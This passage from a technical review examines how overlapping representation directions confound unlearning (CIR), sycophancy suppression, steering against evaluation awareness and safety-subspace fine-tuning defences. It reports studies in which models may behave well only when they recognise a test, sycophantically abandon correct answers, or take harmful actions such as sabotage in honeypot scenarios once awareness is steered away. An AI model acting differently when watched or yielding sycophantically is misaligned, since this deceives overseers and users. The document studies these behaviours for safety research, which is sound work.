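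This experiment also shows that unlearning doesn't always do the most damage to similar examples. With the earlier method, the gap was 0.49 points for all retained images but only 0.31 for the similar ones. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that images with many close neighbours are easier to relearn than unusual ones. All the retained images were also available for the final training, which should restore them according to Dolgova and Stich's third result. Deleting random images from every class also leaves many similar examples behind, unlike removing half of one class or an entire kind of fish.

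### Removing shared representations before the update

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, attribute interference in language models to what different facts have in common. For a single token, the update to a weight matrix is gzᵀ, the product of the gradient g at the layer's output and the activation z entering the layer. The inner product of two such updates is (g₁·g₂)(z₁·z₂), so their cosine is the cosine of the gradients times the cosine of the activations. Two facts therefore interfere strongly only if both their gradients and their activations are similar.

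They calculated the update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" in a small Llama model and compared it with the updates for other sentences:

| Sentence | Similarity of the update |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The capital of France is Paris, in German | 54% |
| The capital of France is Paris, in Russian | 16% |
| Salt contains sodium | 10% |
| The library is quiet | −1% |

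The update overlapped more with the update for a different fact in similar words than with the update for the same fact in another language. Much of it therefore concerns the form of the sentence or the general idea of a capital, not the link between France and Paris. These overlaps are cosines between updates, so they predict the effect of a small step but don't measure how many facts the model loses.

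CIR removes the common part before calculating the update. It collects activations and gradients from the forget texts, then projects out their average and the directions in which they vary most. Sondej and Yang used 24 such directions for activations and 36 for gradients. They projected out directions instead of switching off individual entries because, in superposition, one entry can contribute to many representations.

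For example, suppose the activation for the French capital is (3, 1, 0) and the one for the Spanish capital is (3, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0.9 because they share a large first coordinate. Projecting this coordinate out of the French activation leaves (0, 1, 0), which has an inner product of 0 with the full Spanish activation, so an update along the projected vector doesn't affect the Spanish fact. The projected vector's inner product with the full French activation is 1, down from 10 before the projection, so forgetting the French fact takes a larger step or more steps.

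When Sondej and Yang used the update for the Italian capital to choose which individual weights to leave unchanged, the damage to the Spanish fact was still 33% of the effect on a paraphrase of the French one. Leaving whole rows and columns of the weight matrix unchanged, which is equivalent to removing entries of the activations and gradients, reduced this to 5%. The comparison covers only one fact, but it suggests that retained examples are more useful for identifying which representations to protect than which individual weights to protect.

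They then tested CIR on hazardous biology and cybersecurity facts in Llama-3.1-8B, and stopped unlearning once the loss on general Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, none of the earlier methods they tested reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions by more than about one percentage point, so they let those methods raise the loss by 3%. After further training meant to restore the knowledge, CIR's reduction in accuracy was still 80 times that of the best earlier method for biology and 30 times for cybersecurity. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so the best earlier method's reduction for biology was at most about one point, which makes the ratio look more impressive than the absolute difference.

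Side effects are also measured as an average. A 0.1% rise in the loss on general text shows that the model as a whole is intact, but it could hide a much larger rise in a small area such as harmless virology, where RMU did much of its damage. CIR should protect such knowledge to the extent that the knowledge relies on the common directions that CIR projects out. It would not protect a harmless fact that shares a rarer representation with a hazardous one.

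CIR also assumes that whatever is common across texts is irrelevant to the target. Sondej and Yang consider this reasonable for specific facts, whose representations are relatively rare. They expect it to fail for tendencies such as deception or seeking power, because the representations behind these may be common in ordinary text, in which case CIR would preserve what it was meant to remove.

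## Safety fixes and safety tests that rest on one direction

Tendencies such as sycophancy are harder to define than facts, but researchers often estimate a single direction for a tendency, intervene on that direction, and draw a conclusion about safety from the result. If the direction overlaps with that of a related concept, a fix may remove something useful along with the fault, and researchers testing the model may attribute a change in its behaviour to the wrong cause.

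### Suppressing sycophancy

A sycophantic model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. Researchers often measure the rate at which this happens and treat a fall as evidence that a fix works, but a model that never changed its answers would also get a perfect score. If the "sycophancy" direction partly represents a general willingness to revise answers, suppressing it will also make the model ignore good evidence.

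Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, therefore measured two kinds of answer change separately:

- *Unsupported yielding.* The model starts with a correct answer and switches to a wrong one after the user suggests another answer without giving evidence.
- *Rational updating.* The model starts with a wrong answer and switches to the correct one after seeing a note that supports it. The note appears either as a reference or as the user's own claim.

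They used TruthfulQA and three other datasets, on obscure facts (PopQA), fact-checking (EX-FEVER) and mathematics (AQuA). The table gives averages over the four datasets before any intervention:

| Model | Yielded to pressure | Updated on a reference note | Updated on the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
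| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen yielded far less than the others but updated on reference notes almost as often, so the two behaviours don't have to vary together.

Training often changed yielding to pressure and updating together anyway. Ma's team trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one response over another. Training them to resist pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but made updating worse in 9 of those 12. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.1 yielded 33 percentage points less on fact-checking but also updated 49–54 points less. Training the models to update made them yield more in 7 of the 13 combinations where it improved updating. Even training on both goals at once improved one measure and worsened another in 7 of the 16 combinations.

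These counts include any decline, however small. One counted case is Llama-3.2 on PopQA, where updating fell by 1.2 points with user claims but rose by 5.0 with reference notes. The trade-off is common but not inevitable. On the same dataset, training Llama-3.1 against pressure cut yielding by 42 points and raised updating by 10–11 points.

### Do yielding and updating share a direction?

To explain the trade-off, Ma and colleagues looked for the neurons and attention heads that contributed most to each behaviour. On TruthfulQA, 32–45 of the top 50 neurons for yielding were also in the top 50 for updating, depending on the model. Random selection would produce almost no overlap. They also estimated a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the average activation without feedback from the average with it. The cosine between the two directions, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.40 to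 0.84 across the 16 combinations.

But the method would produce some overlap even if the behaviours had nothing in common. Both directions compare a conversation that has a second user message with one that doesn't, so both include whatever effect *any* second message has. Suppose the yielding direction is s + p and the updating direction is s + q, where s is this shared effect, p and q have length 1, and all three are orthogonal. The cosine between the directions is then

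|s|² / (1 + |s|²).

If s has length 1.22, the cosine is 0.6, even though the parts specific to each behaviour are orthogonal. The neuron comparison has the same problem because it also uses the run without feedback as its baseline. Using a neutral second message as the baseline would remove most of s. The changes in behaviour after training are better evidence of a link than these angles.

### Orthogonalising the two directions

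In a preliminary test on TruthfulQA, Ma and colleagues subtracted from each direction its component along the other. They steered four models at three kinds of location (a layer, attention heads or neurons) with three aims (less yielding, more updating or both), for a total of 36 settings. They called a setting selective if yielding didn't increase and both updating rates rose:

| Model | Selective settings, original directions | Selective settings, orthogonalised |
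|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The number of settings that count as selective doubled from 5 with the original directions to 10 with the orthogonalised ones, but the test set had only 120 questions. The reported decimals imply that Llama-3.1 initially answered 53 of them correctly and 67 incorrectly, so one question changes its updating rate by 1.5 points. In six of the ten selective orthogonalised settings, each gain in updating was one question. The best result for Gemma, which cut yielding by 10.3 points and raised updating by 6.2 and 9.9 points, used the original directions.

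None of the improvement came from steering both behaviours at once, since the number of selective settings of that kind was one both before and after orthogonalisation. This fits the earlier Löwdin example, where orthogonalising two directions before combining them at equal strength changes only the length of the combined vector.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass safety evaluations and still cause harm in use. Developers therefore steer against a direction for evaluation awareness and repeat the test. If the model still behaves well, they have some evidence that its behaviour doesn't depend on noticing the test.

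Overlap between directions can cause two opposite errors when a safety test uses a vector to suppress a model's awareness of being tested. If the vector also suppresses refusal or ethical caution, a model that behaves well for its own reasons will look as if it had been performing for the test. If the vector only stops the model from *mentioning* the test, the model may still recognise it and behave the same, so good behaviour performed for the test can look genuine.

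Anthropic ran this experiment for the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025). Its main test used "honeypots", scenarios that give a model an apparent chance to do something harmful unnoticed. The researchers steered against several vectors, some from sparse autoencoders and some from contrasting prompts:

| Test | Mentioned being tested, unsteered | Harmful actions, unsteered | Harmful actions, steered |
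|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering with ten random sparse-autoencoder features of the same length produced no harmful actions on the honeypots. If each ran on all 100 prompts, that is none in 1,000, so disturbance alone is unlikely to explain a rate of 8–9%. The sabotage test provides weaker evidence, because one additional harmful action out of 50 gives a rate of 2%. Even with steering, Sonnet 4.5 took fewer harmful actions on the honeypots than its predecessor did without steering (about 11%).

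The random features can't rule out a specific overlap between awareness and ethics. Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors might combine the two, but considers this unlikely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. This is weak reassurance, because a vector can affect safety even if its training examples have nothing to do with safety. For example, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) studies how vectors for traits such as openness change the success of attacks on a model's safety training.

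Anthropic also checked 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the awareness features were slightly better than chance at predicting which ones would be harmful. This result can't be an artefact of steering, but a feature that combined awareness and ethics would also produce it.

### Which behaviours changed in Mythos Preview

Anthropic (2026) used three vectors for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, one each for recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. As controls, it extracted vectors from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. These are better controls than random vectors because they come from the same procedure as the first three. The researchers set the vectors' strength to about the highest level that rarely produced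 strange outputs.

Steering against all three awareness vectors made the model mention tests less and behave somewhat worse. Cooperation with human misuse increased the most. Deception increased slightly, but no response scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

We would expect this pattern if the vectors overlap with refusal, because a model with weaker refusal cooperates with misuse more readily. But Anthropic suggested another explanation for similar results in Claude Opus 4.6, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would also consider this in real use. Neutral vectors don't overlap much with refusal, so we can't use them to distinguish these explanations.

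Mowshowitz also reports that steering made the Opus model say less about being tested but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of it. If so, the unchanged behaviours don't show how the model would act in a situation it believed was real.

### Separating awareness from refusal

*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) had already found that steering test awareness in open reasoning models can change how often they comply with harmful requests. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether overlap between test awareness and refusal explains such changes.

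Researchers found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences in which a model mentioned being tested and the rest of its reasoning. They then fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their average activity outside those sentences. Across several models and benchmarks, the share of responses that mentioned being tested fell from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%. Fixing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect.

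In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, refusals also fell, even in responses that hadn't mentioned a test. Losing the written mentions explained only 4–10% of this fall. To measure the role of overlap, the researchers projected the refusal direction out of the change the intervention made to a layer's output, so the intervention no longer altered the output's component along that direction. The model still rarely mentioned tests, but about half of the lost refusals returned.

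About half of the apparent effect of awareness on refusal passed through a single refusal direction. The other half may not come from awareness either, because several directions can affect refusal and the researchers protected only one.

The link between awareness and refusal can still be real. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activity, so a neuron that responds to tests and pushes the model towards refusal provides a path from awareness to refusal. But if the neuron also responds to harmful requests outside tests, holding its activity constant removes refusals that have nothing to do with awareness. The intervention then misrepresents how the model would behave in deployment, where the neuron would still respond to harmful requests.

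Feng, Minegishi and colleagues also used a probe to look for awareness that the model hadn't put into words. Fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the probe's pre-reasoning score by 1.98, compared with 1.07 for random neurons. More than half of the drop may therefore reflect general disturbance rather than a loss of awareness.

### What does an awareness vector represent?

Researchers also disagree about what to contrast with a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model whose output contains a marker more often when the prompt describes an evaluation. Telling the model that it was not in an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, while telling it that it was deployed had a much weaker effect. A deployed model can still be under evaluation, so a vector built by contrasting evaluation with deployment may differ from one built by contrasting evaluation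 with its absence. Steering with vectors was less effective than changing the prompt.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates a model's belief that a test measures capabilities from its belief that the test measures safety, and finds that the first predicts compliance. A vector that averages the two could therefore hide opposite effects on refusal. Steering Qwen3-32B towards evaluation awareness also occasionally made it write that its task was to *administer* an evaluation. An automatic grader counted these responses as awareness, so the researchers had to filter them out.

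In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20b with sycophancy features raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering with scheming-related features. Someone who tested only the scheming-related features might take the increase as evidence of a special link between scheming and evaluation awareness.

Stronger steering doesn't solve these problems. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and steering strength.

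One alternative is to read activations without changing them. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a *natural language autoencoder*, which turns an activation into a written description. The descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested and behaved well without mentioning the test. In other cases it appeared to recognise a test of whether it would refuse and complied anyway, so recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Reading activations avoids the side effects of steering, but it can't show whether awareness of the test caused the behaviour.

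### Protecting safety during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even if the new data are harmless. Some defences therefore look for a "safety subspace", a set of directions in the model's weights that supposedly encode safe behaviour, and use projection to control how fine-tuning changes the weights along those directions. The aim is for the model to learn the new task and stay safe. But if the same directions also support ordinary learning, the projection will block useful changes along with harmful ones.

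Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters:

1. They subtracted the weights of the base model from those of the aligned model. In a second version, they used a model trained only on safe responses instead of the aligned one.
2. They split each matrix of differences into orthogonal directions and kept those with the largest changes as the candidate safety subspace.
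3. They fine-tuned the safer model on new data and projected the resulting update either onto this subspace or out of it.

They compared the candidate with two controls of the same dimension. One used randomly chosen directions from the same matrix of differences, and the other used directions from a random matrix.

If the subspace were specific to safety, harmful training would change the weights inside it more than useful training. The researchers fine-tuned models on 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 unsafe responses. The share of the update inside the subspace grew in proportion to its dimension and was about the same for both kinds of data. The random controls gave similar shares.

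The candidate directions had stronger effects on behaviour than random ones. Keeping only the part of a mathematics update that lay in the subspace gave better mathematics scores than keeping an equally large part in a random subspace, and the same procedure made harmful updates more harmful. Ponkshe's team concluded that these directions make a model generally sensitive to training. However, some differences were small. With three quarters of the directions kept, Llama-3.2-1B scored 3.66 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for the controls.

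In a more practical test, the researchers fine-tuned models on a mix of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update inside the candidate safety subspace. This worked worse than removing random directions, because mathematics scores fell faster while harmfulness fell at about the same rate.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the subspaces occupied by the updates from useful, harmful and safety training. The harmful and safety subspaces were never the most similar pair, and were sometimes the least similar. They should have been the most similar if harmful and safety training changed the same part of the model in opposite ways. Activations for harmful and helpful prompts also overlapped.

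These results are strong evidence against defences that use the largest differences between a base and an aligned model, but weaker evidence that *no* subspace isolates safety. Alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so the largest differences may mostly reflect that, and the candidate subspace could miss a small change specific to safety. Removing a refusal direction from activations can also stop most refusals with little effect on many standard tests, so at least some safety behaviour can be changed fairly selectively.

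*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports a more positive result for steering, in which a constrained method called CAST largely preserves a steering vector's intended effect. On multiple-choice questions, the largest loss was 1.0%, for corrigibility and power-seeking in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This doesn't contradict the results on safety subspaces, because adjusting one steering vector is a simpler problem than filtering a fine-tuning update spread across a whole model.

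### Controls for overlap

Four controls help distinguish the effect of a concept from the effect of an overlapping one:

- *Random vectors of equal length.* These test whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, but they hardly test for overlap. In 4,096 dimensions, a steering vector that has a cosine of 0.3 with a refusal direction pushes activations about 19 times as far along it as a typical random vector does. A stricter control would give the random vector the same overlap, using c·r + √(1 − c²)·n, where r is a unit vector along the refusal direction, c is the steering vector's cosine with it, and n is a random unit vector orthogonal to r. If this vector reduces refusals as much as the awareness vector does, the reduction isn't evidence about awareness.
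- *Comparison at equal side effect.* Vectors of equal length don't necessarily disturb a model equally. Only about 1% of directions strongly affected the output in Shafran and Geva's experiments, so a random vector may do little simply because later layers ignore most of it. Researchers can instead adjust the strengths until both vectors change predictions on neutral text by the same amount, as Sadeghi and Becker did.
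- *Several extraction methods.* A conclusion shouldn't depend on one estimate of a direction. For example, relying on SAL alone would have overstated how much language models depend on part of speech. In the Sonnet 4.5 honeypots, harmful actions ranged from 0% to 9% depending on the vector. Agreement between methods is only reassuring if they use different examples, because a confounder in shared examples can affect all of them.
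- *Direct measurement of the neighbouring concept.* A small cosine can't replace this test. For sycophancy, researchers need to measure whether the model still accepts good evidence. For evaluation awareness, they need to measure refusal and the recognition of harm separately, including on requests that the unsteered model doesn't take for a test. General benchmarks often omit such measures. Yang and colleagues note that AxBench, for example, checks for side effects only on fluency and instruction following.
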